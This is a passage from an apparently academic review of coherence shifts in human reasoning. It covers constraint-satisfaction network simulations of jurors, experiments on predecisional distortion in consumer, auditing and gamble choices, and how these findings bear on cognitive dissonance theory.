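| 10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 0.34 | −0.16 | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| 30 | 0.63 | −0.54 | 0.71 | −0.69 |
| 40 | 0.76 | −0.71 | 0.82 | −0.81 |
| Settled | 0.78 | −0.75 | 0.83 | −0.83 |

B's activation rises to about 0.03 in the sixth cycle, then falls below zero by the thirteenth, although its outside support never changes. The juror, who would have mildly agreed with B considered alone, ends up firmly rejecting it without having learned anything against it.

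The early cycles explain why such a small difference matters. Let *d* be A's activation minus B's, and let *v* be the activation of guilt minus that of innocence. While all the activations are close to zero, the limits hardly matter and the rule reduces to two equations:

*next d = 1.05d + 0.10v + 0.01*

*next v = 0.10d + 1.15v*

The constant 0.01 is the difference in outside support. Each gap increases both itself and the other. Once the verdict gap is about 1.6 times the argument gap, the links alone make both grow by about 21% per cycle, which would double them in under four cycles. Growth slows as the units approach their limits.

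When the network has settled, A's net input is 0.178, and only 0.02 of that comes from outside. The rest comes from the guilt verdict and the rejection of B, both of which A helped produce. Under Bayes' rule, the leaning toward guilt should not affect how strong A seems, but in the network it provides much of A's support.

Swapping the two outside inputs reverses the outcome. B settles at 0.78 and A at −0.75, with innocence at 0.83 and guilt at −0.83. Two jurors whose first impressions differ by as little as 0.01 per argument can therefore end up on opposite sides, each rejecting the argument that the other finds most convincing. But swapping the inputs only after the network has settled on guilt does not change the verdict. A falls to 0.77, B rises to −0.74, and guilt stays at 0.83.

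The final activations also don't show how close the two verdicts were. Under Blokpoel and van Rooij's scoring rule, each verdict satisfies all four links and scores 0.50. Adding the outside support for the argument each verdict accepts raises guilt to 0.52 and innocence to 0.51.

With four propositions, you can find the highest score by checking all 16 ways to accept or reject them. With a thousand, there are 2^1,000 combinations, and no known efficient method always finds the best one. Blokpoel and van Rooij classify network programs like ECHO as shortcuts that may not find it. They also warn that a combination with nearly the highest score can differ greatly from the best one, so a very coherent view of a case may accept and reject quite different propositions from the most coherent view.

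### Simulating the libel case

Holyoak and Simon used a variant of ECHO called Co3, which Holyoak had presented in 1993 with Barbara Spellman and Jodie Ullman. The simulation represented one imaginary student from Experiment 3, who decides the libel case and then the dispute over bonuses at Infoscience. It had three stages of 50 cycles each.

The first stage represents the student's opinions before the case. The outside unit had links of 0.01 or −0.01 to the arguments, except for a link of −0.02 to the claim that the law should regulate speech on the Internet. The only links between arguments were weak ones within two pairs that directly contradicted each other. After 50 cycles, the activations ranged from −0.28, for the claim about regulation, to 0.18. The student mildly agreed with four of the arguments that would later help Quest and four that would help Smith.

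In the second stage the student reads the case. Holyoak and Simon gave each argument a link of 0.10 to the verdict it supports and a link of −0.10 to the argument it directly opposes. They put a link of −0.20 between the two verdicts and left the outside links unchanged. After 50 more cycles, the verdict for Smith had an activation of 0.92. The student had begun with only a slight dislike of regulation, but now accepted every argument for Smith and strongly rejected every argument for Quest.

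Co3 can also add randomness to the updating, and some runs of the same network then end in a verdict for Quest, with all the arguments reversed. In this model, a person's initial opinions make one verdict more likely but don't determine it.

In the third stage, Holyoak and Simon switched off everything from the libel case except the two analogies and the verdicts they supported, and linked these to their counterparts in the Infoscience dispute. The student had originally liked both analogies equally, but now preferred the one to the telephone system and decided the second case accordingly. Although the source of Infoscience's profits has nothing to do with telephones, the student also came to attribute them to the company's new computers and not to its employees.

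Holyoak and Simon present the simulation as a "sufficiency proof", which shows that constraint satisfaction can produce this pattern of shifts but not that people's minds work this way. They built the network by hand, based on the connections they thought a student would make, and did not try to match the size of the real shifts. The imaginary student ends up with almost all-or-nothing opinions, while the real students' opinions stayed fairly mild. Co3 also keeps no record of earlier opinions, so it cannot reproduce the students' distorted memories of them.

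### Weather forecasts and city sizes

A better test is to fix the network's settings in advance and see whether it predicts what people do. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler did this with much simpler decisions in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, a 2008 preprint that became a journal article in 2010. They used a parallel constraint satisfaction model, a network that updates all its units together by the same rule as ECHO. It has a unit for each option and one for each cue, which is a piece of information that points to an option. The links from the outside unit depend on how much the person trusts each cue.

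The main alternative was a family of simple rules of thumb. In one of them, "take the best", people find the most trustworthy cue that distinguishes between the options and ignore the rest. People have no reason to change how much they trust a cue while deciding, either under this rule or under more thorough methods that weigh all the cues.

In Experiment 1, 74 students rated how much they would rely on four well-known sources of weather forecasts, on a scale from −100 to 100. Half an hour later, they chose between two vacation spots. Three sources predicted better weather for one spot, and the fourth, a television station, predicted better weather for the other. The dissenting source was one of two stations, depending on the group. Almost everyone went with the majority, including 21 of the 23 students who had initially trusted the dissenting station most. When they rated the sources again,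 they trusted the dissenting station less and the other three more. The changes were small, averaging less than 10 points, but each of the two stations lost trust only in the group where it dissented, a pattern that merely answering the same questions twice would not produce.

In Experiment 2, 65 students considered the same problem without making a choice, and their ratings shifted in the same directions. In Experiment 3, students considered a quiz question about which of two German cities was larger. City A was a state capital. City B was not, but it had a university, an international airport and a top-league soccer team. The students estimated how reliably each feature indicates that a city is the larger one, first before seeing the problem and again after thinking about it but before making a choice. The average estimate for state capitals fell from 76.5% to 70.9%, but the estimates for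 the other features did not rise much.

The third result is interesting because the students were estimating a fact about cities in general, and an unanswered question about two unnamed cities gave them no information about how often state capitals are larger than other cities. The evidence is weaker in other ways, though, because neither Experiment 2 nor Experiment 3 had a second group with a different pattern of cues, and the researchers excluded three of the 63 students in Experiment 3 for extreme answers.

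Glöckner and colleagues then simulated each student individually, using the same values for decay and the other settings throughout. The model correctly predicted 96% of the choices in Experiment 1 and 75% in Experiment 3. Most students chose the same option, so always predicting the more popular one would have done about as well, with about 95% correct in Experiment 1 and 77% in Experiment 3.

The model's predictions for the final ratings correlated with the students' actual ratings at between 0.45 and 0.87. But the model was given each student's first ratings, which are already a good guide to the later ones. In Experiment 1, the model added a little to what the first ratings predicted on their own. This contribution fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in one analysis (p below 0.10) and passed it in another that also allowed for differences between the groups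 and the sources (p below 0.05). The experiments therefore support the predicted direction of the shifts better than they support the model's predictions for individuals.

The number of cycles a network of this kind takes to settle can also be used to predict how long a person takes to decide. In the four-unit example, halving the difference in outside support delays the outcome by about four cycles, so closer cases should take longer. Glöckner and colleagues report that in earlier studies their model predicted choices, response times and confidence better than the simple rules did in certain settings, though they also cite a study that suggests otherwise.

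In 2014 Andreas Glöckner, Benjamin Hilbig and Marc Jekel tested a more fully specified version of the network model against the idea that people switch between strategies. Both accounts could explain how choices changed with the task, but response times, confidence and eye movements fit the network model better. These results are good evidence that people weigh many cues together, but only indirect evidence about coherence shifts, because a model could predict choices and response times well even if people didn't re-rate any cue.

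### One process for many biases

Simon and Read make a much broader claim for the same kind of network. Psychologists have named a great many biases (one catalog lists 188) and have usually explained each on its own. Simon and Read argue that constraint satisfaction accounts for many of the best-known ones, including these:

- Confirmation bias: a conclusion that a person already holds changes how they interpret new evidence.
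- The halo effect: a good impression of one trait improves judgments of unrelated traits, because all of them have links to the overall impression.
- Hindsight bias: once people know how something turned out, they see the earlier events as having pointed that way all along.
- Motivated reasoning: wanting a conclusion to be true makes the evidence for it look stronger.

They do not regard the process itself as faulty, because it usually lets people turn a confusing mass of cues into a usable conclusion. At a dinner party, for example, a guest may combine a stranger's accent, clothes, wit and age into one impression. Biases arise when units or links are too strong or should not be there, and the network processes them like legitimate ones.

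In the four-unit example, suppose the evidence gives A and B equal outside support of 0.01, and the juror's dislike of the defendant adds another 0.01 to A. The inputs are the same as before, so guilt again settles at 0.83. The juror also ends up with a low opinion of B and can cite that as a reason for the verdict without mentioning the dislike.

Simon and Read limit the claim to tasks in which people combine many considerations into a single conclusion. They do not try to explain where those considerations come from or to cover every known bias. They take the findings on each bias as established and don't reject all other explanations, but they prefer their own because it is simple and broad and fits what scientists know about the brain. These are reasonable grounds for pursuing a theory, but they are not a test of it, because Simon and Read already knew the biases they set out to explain.

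### Whether a flexible network can fit anything

A modeler building such a network must choose, among other things, which propositions to include, which ones to link and how strong to make the links. With enough freedom in these choices, the modeler can reproduce almost any result after the fact. If the links among the four units are a tenth as strong and nothing else changes, A settles at 0.28 and B at 0.13, close to their values in isolation, and both verdicts stay near zero. The same kind of network can therefore produce a large shift or almost none, unless something independent of the result determines the strength of the links.

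In *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naive Physics*, Ranney and Thagard used ECHO to simulate how people's beliefs about physics changed over time. Even at that early stage, they discussed how sensitive the results were to the way they represented those beliefs.

Glöckner and colleagues had made a similar complaint about their opponents, that researchers who believe people have a toolbox of simple rules can respond to any awkward finding by adding another rule. Glöckner and Betsch (2011), in *The empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making*, later set out the general standard, which they took from the philosopher Karl Popper. A theory has more content the more possible outcomes it rules out, so it should apply to many situations and make precise predictions about each. Marewski (2010), in *On the Theoretical Precision and Strategy Selection Problem of a Single-Strategy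 Approach*, questioned the precision of the network model itself. The dispute was still open when Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner (2018) reviewed it together.

By Popper's standard, Simon and Read's framework is broad but imprecise, because it does not set the strength of its links in advance. The model of the weather forecasts is much narrower but more precise. It sets most of its links in advance and bases the others on ratings that people give before they see the problem. A rise in trust in a cue that opposes the chosen option would count against it. Some rival models also let evidence build up gradually for each option, but their links run only from cues to options, so they predict no change in how much people trust the cues.

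Scharf, Forst and colleagues, in *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, derived more detailed predictions from the 2014 version of the model. Their simulation implied that trust should not shift for a weather app that forecasts the same weather for both places, and that it should shift most for the apps people initially trusted least. Preliminary results from two experiments agree with both predictions. The second result is weaker evidence for the model, because people may rate sources they care little about less consistently, which would also produce larger changes. Scharf and colleagues made the prediction about apps that favor neither place before they had the ratings, which could have contradicted it.

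## Distorting new information toward the current favorite in consumer, managerial and auditing choices

The network model implies that people will misread new information as soon as they have a favorite. Consumer choices are a good place to test this because researchers can present information in small pieces, each written to favor neither product. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) started with choices between restaurants. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, they gave some people a prior preference for one option and let others develop a preference as they read. Both groups rated new information as more favorable to whichever option was ahead.

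### One choice, one item at a time

In *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness*, Russo and Chaxel (2010) had students choose between two beach resorts, Club Zephyr and Club Helios, for a spring break vacation. The students read five passages of about 100 words, each comparing the resorts on one topic, such as amenities, atmosphere or location. The researchers had tested and rewritten the passages until each was roughly neutral. After every passage, the students rated which resort it favored, from 1 to 9 with 5 as neutral. They then named the leading resort and rated how far ahead it was, from 50 to 100.

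Suppose a student fills in this questionnaire, where low ratings favor Zephyr. She reads about the amenities, slightly prefers Zephyr's pool and gives the passage a 4. She then names Zephyr as the leader, with a confidence of 60. Her rating does not yet show distortion, because she had no favorite when she read the passage.

The next passage describes both resorts as lively at night and sleepy during the day. Without a favorite, she would have given it a 5. But Zephyr is ahead, so she pictures fun nights at Zephyr and dull days at Helios and gives the passage a 3, a distortion of 2 points. Her confidence rises to 70, so she favors Zephyr more strongly when she reads the next passage, on location. By the fifth passage her confidence may be 85, although only the description of the pool favored Zephyr.

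The real distortions were smaller. Students who read only the passages distorted them by an average of 0.47 points. The average was 1.02 among students who first watched a television commercial for each resort. Zephyr's commercial was cheerful throughout, while the one for Helios opened in a noisy office. Of 22 students who saw only the commercials, 15 preferred Zephyr, so the commercials probably led many viewers to favor one resort before they read anything. When students watched the commercials after the passages, the average distortion was 0.41, about the same as with no commercials.

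Russo and Chaxel measured these scores from the midpoint of the scale, so the scores may reflect real preferences as well as distortion. A student who likes quiet places may sincerely prefer the same resort for its atmosphere, its location and its activities. Her later ratings would then agree with her early favorite because both reflect her taste. This could account for some of the 0.47, but it doesn't explain well why students who saw the commercials first scored higher. A favorite that comes from a commercial should depend less on a student's tastes than one she formed by reading about the resorts.

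### Favorites that nobody asked for

People can distort product information even when they start with no preferred brand. In *Predecisional Distortion of Product Information*, Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998) ran two experiments in which people learned about two hypothetical brands one attribute at a time. Most of the information was too mixed to decide between the brands, yet people still came to favor one and distorted the next attribute to support it. They did so even when they did not have to choose, because they formed a preference privately. The distortion was about twice as large as the distortion that cognitive dissonance researchers had found after decisions.

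In the second experiment, some of the information did favor one brand, but substantial distortion remained. Clear evidence could change the leader, and people then distorted the information that followed in favor of the new one, which loyalty to a first impression can't explain. If the imaginary student learned that Zephyr's beach was closed for repairs, she would probably switch to Helios, and the next neutral passage would seem to her to favor Helios.

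These results also create a problem for market researchers, who often infer what buyers care about by asking them to compare products in pairs. A buyer who leans toward one laptop may overrate its screen. The researcher would then conclude that buyers care about screens, even though the rating partly reflects this buyer's preference for the whole laptop.

### Auditors and salespeople

Students choosing an imaginary vacation have little reason to be careful, so Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) studied two groups of professionals in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*. The auditors were 90 employees of the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick at a training session, and the salespeople were 76 representatives of a large drug company at a quarterly meeting (publisher's announcement, INFORMS, *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes – Says Study of Two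 Professions*, 2000).

The researchers expected the auditors to distort less, partly because a biased audit can expose them to lawsuits. They expected the salespeople, who succeed by sounding convinced, to distort more. Everyone made three decisions, one of them from their own profession. Auditors decided which of two client companies should come first, and salespeople decided which of two physicians to visit on a short trip. The other two decisions were choosing a restaurant for a business dinner and choosing between two dry cleaners, which the researchers could compare with students' answers.

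Both the auditors and the salespeople distorted the information substantially, though the auditors distorted it significantly less. The salespeople's distortion averaged 1.37 points on the restaurant decision, more than that of the beach-resort students who had seen commercials first. Expertise did not help much, since distortion was only a little lower in professional decisions than in other decisions.

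Some participants expected to have to justify their decisions, as they would to a supervisor. This expectation reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors. Russo and his coauthors suggest that auditors already behave as if someone will review their work. Accountability may also help only people who distort a lot to begin with. The experiment cannot show that auditing makes people more careful, because cautious people may be more likely to become auditors.

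In a 2025 study of a hypothetical consumer choice, Doh, Rim, Kim and Lee put some people in a prevention focus, in which they concentrate on avoiding losses and mistakes, and others in a promotion focus, in which they concentrate on gains. The prevention-focused group distorted information more, which complicates the idea that caution protects people from distortion. If auditors are the more prevention-minded profession, this is the opposite of what a simple explanation of the 2000 results would predict. However, an experimenter's prompt is very different from years of working under legal liability, and a single study of a consumer choice is limited evidence.

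Other attempts to identify who is most prone to distortion have mostly failed. Neither cognitive reflection scores nor a general preference for consistency predicts it. But people who are in a good mood distort more, as do people who are more confident in the option they currently favor. Recent work on entrepreneurs and business students has focused on the link with confidence.

A supervisor who reviews a decision may not spot the distortion, because the decision-maker sincerely believes that the information supported the choice and the supervisor often knows less about the details. In the beach-resort experiment, Russo and Chaxel asked students to divide 100 points among the commercials and the passages according to how much each had mattered. The commercials received about 19 points whether they came first or last, so students seemed not to notice that an early commercial had also changed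 how they read the passages.

Requiring people to read everything does not prevent this distortion either. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, point out that people come across some information without looking for it but have to evaluate all the information they acquire. An auditor who has to open every file can still interpret what she reads in favor of the conclusion she is leaning toward.

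### Job offers and changing priorities

Someone who starts to favor a job with a short commute might decide that the commute is more pleasant than she had thought, or that commuting matters more than salary. The rating in Russo's procedure does not distinguish between these two changes. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) therefore measured both in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, using ratings before and after a choice.

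In their first experiment, 80 students rated how desirable various job features would be and how much weight they would give to commute, office, vacation and salary. Then they received two imaginary offers from department store chains:

| Feature | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Vacation | Minimal | Generous |

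For half the students choosing between two jobs, Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best was in a dull industrial area. For the other half, the locations were reversed. When Splendor had the good location, 92% chose it, and when it had the bad one, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. Location is a reasonable basis for choosing a job, but the students also came to rate the other features of the chosen job as more desirable and those of the rejected job as less desirable. They changed how much weight they gave to commute, office and vacation too, but not salary.

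Simon and his coauthors conclude that one decisive feature changed how students evaluated unrelated ones. They assigned locations randomly, so comparing students by location would have tested this cleanly, but their main comparison was between students who chose different jobs. Most students chose the job that the location favored, so comparing by location would probably have given a similar result.

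The second experiment, with another 80 students, left out the location and added that a corporation might buy one of the chains and eliminate its new jobs, which gave the students a reason to wait. The students rated the features again while they waited, and only then said which way they were leaning. The researchers dropped four students who later switched.

The evidence that preferences shifted before the decision comes almost entirely from people who went on to choose the Bonnie's Best job. Their combined score for desirability and weight, on which lower numbers favored that job, fell from −0.11 to −0.23 during the wait. It then fell to −0.27 after the choice, but this last change was not reliable. Among those who chose Splendor, the score barely moved during the wait, from 0.07 to 0.08, and then rose to 0.11.

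The shifts were also smaller than in the libel case. Simon and colleagues attribute this partly to the kind of information involved. People can come to see either of two analogies as the better one, but they will still prefer a higher salary to a lower one and can change only how much the difference matters to them.

When a choice depends on preferences, such shifts can also be read more charitably, as people discovering what they like by thinking about it. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, asked people to rate 100 snacks, choose between them in pairs, and rate them again. Ratings of pleasure and nutrition both moved in favor of the chosen snack, and the shifts were largest when the two snacks had started out close in overall value. Similar changes appeared when people did other tasks with the snacks between the two rounds of ratings instead of choosing.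 Lee and Holyoak think that actively considering the options makes a person's sense of their value more precise.

More precise ratings would widen the gap between two snacks even without any bias, much like the statistical problem that Chen and Risen identified. As a control, they had some people rate everything twice before choosing, so that the choice could not have changed the ratings. They found an apparent shift even then. But Lee and Holyoak cite several later studies in which the shift was significantly larger when people chose after the first rating and before the second, so some of the effect remains after this correction. A better way to show that a leaning distorts new information is to have researchers pick at random which option leads.

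### Gambles with known odds

Michael DeKay's group did this with gambles, where there seems to be little left to interpret. In one experiment, 515 students considered pairs of risky options in five settings, including a marble game at a state fair and a physician's choice between two drugs. The numbers followed the same pattern in every setting. Students in the marble game might learn these facts about two urns, one line at a time:

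| Information | Urn A | Urn B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize for a winning marble | $32 | $20 |
| Chance of winning | 26% | 29% |
| Loss for a losing marble | $6 | $8 |
| Chance of losing | 23% | 12% |
| Chance of neither | 51% | 59% |

The first item always strongly favored one option, which the researchers chose at random. A control group of 84 students rated the same items with different labels on every pair of urns, so they could not build up a preference.

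The other students distorted the later items by an average of 0.41 points toward the option that the first item had favored. Personal taste can't explain this, because which option the first item favored was random. When the researchers instead measured each item's distortion toward whichever option was leading at the time, the average was 0.46 and did not differ reliably between the five settings. Students couldn't dispute that 29% is more than 26%, but they still had to judge how much a difference of three percentage points mattered.

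Some of that judgment may have been correct arithmetic. Three extra chances in a hundred are worth 60 cents if the prize is $20 and 96 cents if it is $32, so students who already knew that Urn B had the smaller prize had a reason to value its better odds less. The control group did not have that information. The researchers told students to consider only the new item, but the score may still include some adjustments of this kind.

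Distortion shrank with practice, from about 0.5 points on the first of four similar problems to 0.3 on the fourth. In a second experiment, with 214 students, some could see all the earlier information about the gambles while they read each new item, which raised the average distortion from 0.41 to 1.16 points. Seeing why they favored a gamble seems to have strengthened their preference for it. Yet their final choices were no more biased than those of the other students, perhaps because they reassessed the gambles once they had all the information.

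Scores of 0.41 and 0.46 are near the low end of what researchers find with verbal descriptions, as one would expect if precise numbers leave less room for interpretation. But the ranges for numerical and verbal information overlap. Carlson and Pearo (2004) found an average of 0.43 among people choosing between two real wines.

Distortion can still have large consequences. DeKay reports in his review that it changed the dollar values people put on gambles by about 30% of the gambles' average value. In other experiments, people decided how to respond to risks such as a warning that a dam might fail. Some distorted the possible outcomes so much that one response looked better whether or not the dam failed, which made the probability of failure irrelevant to the decision as they saw it.

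### Raising the leader and lowering its rival

Researchers who study consumer choices can separate proleader distortion (overrating the current favorite) from antitrailer distortion (underrating its rival) by asking people to rate each option's attributes on a separate scale. For example, people choosing between two apartments rate each kitchen separately, and the researcher compares their ratings with those of people who are not choosing to see whether they show either distortion or both.

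Two studies from 2014, one by Blanchard, Carlson and Meloy and the other by DeKay's group, found that people choosing between two dry cleaners, backpacks or apartments distorted new information in favor of the leading option about as much as they distorted it against the other option. But the physicians studied by Nurek and colleagues mostly distorted information against the rival diagnosis.

DeKay's group also included descriptions that were identical for both apartments, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors". People still distorted these in favor of the apartment they preferred, and the size of the distortion helped predict their final choice. This is some of the clearest evidence against personal taste as the explanation, because someone who loves renovated interiors should love them equally in both apartments.

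Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, found in three experiments that people distort information even when they are judging only one product. A good first impression made later attributes look better, and a bad one made them look worse. Meloy told Medical Xpress (2014) that people with two choices act almost as if they were trying to differentiate the alternatives in their minds. That description suits a choice between two options but works less well for a single product, which has no rival. Bond and his coauthors argue that people are trying to keep their view of the product consistent, which would produce distortion with any number of options.

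Choices among many options are harder to interpret. When people chose among six restaurants in the study by Blanchard and his coauthors, they overrated the leader, rated the runner-up about as people with no preference did, and underrated the others, more so the lower they ranked. DeKay notes that people trying to find the best option would seem to have little reason to underrate the worst ones. The pattern makes more sense as a by-product of consistency, since a restaurant that someone already dislikes will seem to have a worse menu too. However, participants had to rank all six restaurants after every new attribute. People choosing where to eat rarely do that, so the steady decline from first place to last may partly reflect the task.

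### Whether the questions create the effect

Russo's procedure repeatedly asks people which option is leading. Simon and colleagues raised the concern that this might create the preference it is supposed to measure, or make people feel that they should stick with the option they named.

To test whether answering questions along the way affected the choice, Russo and Chaxel had one group watch the commercials and read the passages without any questions. In that group 69% chose Zephyr, compared with 68% of those who answered the questions. But with only about 40 students in each group, these results are compatible with a real difference of up to 20 percentage points in either direction.

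DeKay's group ran a larger test with 223 students choosing between gambles. As before, the researchers randomly decided which gamble the first item favored, and 107 of the students answered no questions until their final choice. The first item influenced the choices of these students and of the other students. The influence was stronger among those who had answered no questions, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Carlson, Meloy and Russo had found in 2006 that omitting the questions made no significant difference when people chose between winter coats.

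All these tests are indirect: they compare final choices, because researchers can't measure how someone interprets an item without asking about it. An early item can also influence a choice by being more memorable or getting more attention, and in the gamble experiments distortion explained only part of the early item's influence.

The effect does not seem to require people to name a leader, although asking them to name one could still make it larger or smaller. In the job-offer study, students rated the features during the wait, before anyone asked which offer they were leaning toward, and the ratings of at least those who preferred Bonnie's Best had already shifted. They had answered questions about the same features earlier, before there were any offers to prefer. Students who considered weather forecasts without choosing a vacation spot also changed their ratings, and nobody had asked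 them to name a favorite.

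## Cognitive dissonance or constraint satisfaction

People change their ratings of job features and weather forecasts before anyone asks which option they prefer. The theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, doesn't easily explain this, because it attributes such changes to the discomfort of conflicting thoughts. In the classic experiments, researchers got people to tell a lie, insult someone or eat grasshoppers. Simon and Holyoak recall that the participants then came to believe the lie, think less of the person they had insulted, and like the taste of grasshoppers.

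Festinger applied the theory to choices as well. A juror who votes to convict still knows about the evidence for innocence, which now conflicts with what she has done. She can feel better by concluding that the evidence was weak. In 1964 Festinger insisted that this process starts only after the decision, when a person has committed herself to a course of action that is hard to take back. Until then, he wrote, there is an "absence of any systematic, biasing re-evaluation of alternatives".

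Constraint satisfaction has no such turning point. The arguments and verdicts start raising and lowering one another's acceptance as soon as the juror thinks about them together. The two theories therefore make different predictions:

| Question | Festinger's dissonance theory | Constraint satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When do ratings shift? | After commitment to a decision | While the person is still thinking, and perhaps afterwards too |
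| Do people have to decide anything? | Yes | No, trying to make sense of the material is enough |
| Do they have to feel discomfort? | Yes | No |
| Which ratings shift? | Those that conflict with what the person did | Any with links to the emerging conclusion, even if the person has no stake in them |

Later dissonance theorists disagreed about what the theory requires. In 1968 Elliot Aronson argued that it makes its clearest predictions when people's behavior conflicts with their view of themselves as competent and moral. Others said that dissonance depends on people acting freely, committing themselves in public or feeling responsible for the consequences. Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued in 1984 that the consequences had to be bad, which Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues disputed in 1996. Robert Abelson, who had worked on consistency theories since the 1950s, complained that dissonance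 research had shrunk to studying how people "recover from experimentally engineered major embarrassments". Under most of these later versions, a student who reads about a stranger's lawsuit has little reason to feel dissonance.

### Rating the arguments before naming a side

In the first libel experiment, most of the shift came before the verdict, but the students had already told the researchers which way they were leaning. Naming a side might work as a small commitment. *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001) tested this with 50 new students and the same lawsuit. As before, the students had to wait for another judge's ruling. Half of them stated a leaning and then rated the arguments. The other half rated the arguments first, and the researchers asked which way they were leaning only on a later page.

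Students who rated the arguments before naming a side shifted about as much as those who named a side first. If naming a side caused the shift, the students who rated first should have shifted less, or not at all. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the shift clearly did not depend on being asked which side they leaned toward.

These students still knew that they would have to give a verdict, so some may have made up their minds early. In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues gave 125 students the case as a memory task. They told the students to remember the main ideas of the arguments and didn't mention judges or verdicts. The students then rated the arguments and reported whether they were leaning toward one side, before they learned that they would be deciding the case.

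A third experiment split 166 students into three groups. One group expected to decide the case, another to hear the full story later from a better-informed student, and the last to explain the arguments to someone who had not seen them.

The table shows how far apart the eventual Quest and Smith voters were in their average agreement with Quest, on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers excluded students whose verdict differed from their earlier leaning, and the table does too.

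| Experiment | Before the case | After reading it, before the verdict | After the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting to decide (47 students) | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorizing (120 students) | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Deciding, receiving or explaining (157 students) | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In each experiment, between 74% and 82% of the widening happened before the verdict. The correlations among the six points and the verdict also rose early. Before the case, only one or two of the 21 were significantly positive. By the interim ratings, 16 were significantly positive in the first experiment, 18 in the second and 19 in the third. Another 25 students answered the isolated questions twice without seeing the lawsuit, and their ratings showed no such shift.

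The three groups in the third experiment shifted about equally, which surprised the researchers. Robert Zajonc had found in 1960 that people who expected to pass information on organized it more coherently than people who expected to receive more of it. Simon and colleagues suggest that the case, which took most students 20 to 30 minutes, made everyone think hard about the arguments, whatever their task.

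These results seriously undermine the claim that re-evaluation happens only after commitment, but they don't show that the students were undecided when they gave the interim ratings. Only 17 of the 341 students in the three experiments later changed sides, so most had probably settled on a view by the time of those ratings, even if they had no reason to expect to make a decision. People tend to pick a side in a lawsuit, as they do when watching a match between two unfamiliar teams. Still, a private opinion that nobody asked for and that a student could drop without consequence is not what Festinger meant by commitment.

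The memory experiment shows that the shift can occur when people don't expect to decide, but not that memorizing alone produces it. The students could look back at the case while they rated the arguments, so they may have formed their view only when they had to evaluate what they had read.

### Bets and mixed findings

In 1968, in one of the best-known studies supporting Festinger, Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a racetrack to estimate their horse's chance of winning. Those who had just placed a bet were more optimistic than those who were about to. This suggests that betting raises confidence, but it doesn't show that people were impartial beforehand. The people waiting to bet had already picked a horse, and the researchers hadn't asked them about it while they were still choosing.

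In *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions* (Brownstein, 2003), participants read about the horses in a simulated race and rated each horse's chances three times before betting and again afterwards. Their ratings of the horse they eventually bet on rose before the bet and rose again right after it. The rise before the bet occurred even among people who did not expect to bet. It was larger when the task was more important and among people who knew more about racing.

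Some of that early rise would happen without any bias. People bet on the horse that looks best to them at the end, so even if their estimates changed at random, the chosen horse would usually be one whose estimate had risen. But random change doesn't obviously explain why importance and expertise made the rise larger.

Brownstein's review *Biased predecision processing* (2003) covered ten lines of research, from dissonance to groupthink, and concluded that many studies had found bias before the decision but some had not. Counting studies doesn't measure how large the bias usually is. The studies that found no bias also matter for constraint satisfaction, because its proponents can easily explain away a missing shift by adjusting the links in their models.

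Simon and colleagues limit their conclusion to complex, ambiguous decisions with strong considerations on both sides. They do not claim that it applies to simple choices based on taste, or to cases where nearly everything favors one option. This limit could reconcile some of the findings, but they did not test it.

### Wanting things to fit

A network of constraints can settle into a coherent state without any motive, but people might also want their thoughts to agree and interpret new information to fit. *The Goal of Consistency as a Cause of Information Distortion* (Russo, Carlson, Meloy and Yong, 2008) tested whether this goal leads people to distort information.

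They used two methods. In one, they activated a goal without participants noticing, which psychologists call nonconscious priming, and measured whether distortion increased. In the other, they measured how active several goals already were while people were deciding. Both methods suggested that the goal behind the distortion was consistency. According to *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*, a later study of coherence shifts before decisions, the results also ruled out a desire to save effort, one of the most common explanations of why people simplify mixed evidence.

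Priming experiments in social psychology have often failed to replicate, so the agreement between the two methods is important. *A Goal‐Priming Approach to Cognitive Consistency* later tested a priming method in three studies. People primed with a consistency goal evaluated incoming information with more bias. They also responded faster in a word-recognition task and reported that the goal was more active. Russo adds that researchers know how to strengthen the goal but have not found a good way to switch it off. Without one, it is hard to tell how much distortion would remain in people who did not care about consistency at all.

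The goal of consistency is a motive, like dissonance, but it operates before the decision and doesn't require distress or a threat to the self. It is also compatible with a constraint-satisfaction network. A person who badly wants her views to fit together might think longer about how they bear on one another, which would give the network's links more time to affect those views. We can't tell from the priming results whether this happens or whether people deliberately try to make the new information fit.

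### Dissonance inside a network

The two theories look less like rivals when dissonance is treated as a case of constraint satisfaction. In *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, Shultz and Lepper (1996) built a network, the consonance model, that simulated the two main kinds of dissonance experiment. In insufficient-justification studies, people do something they would normally avoid, with little outside pressure that would explain it, and then change their attitude to match. In free-choice studies, the kind Chen and Risen criticized, people rate options before and after choosing between them.

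The model reproduced the findings of both, and in several cases it fitted people's answers better than dissonance theory did. Shultz and Lepper attribute the better fit partly to constraints that dissonance theory leaves out and partly to the precision of a computer model, which has to calculate how much each rating will change. Festinger's theory mostly predicts only the direction of the change.

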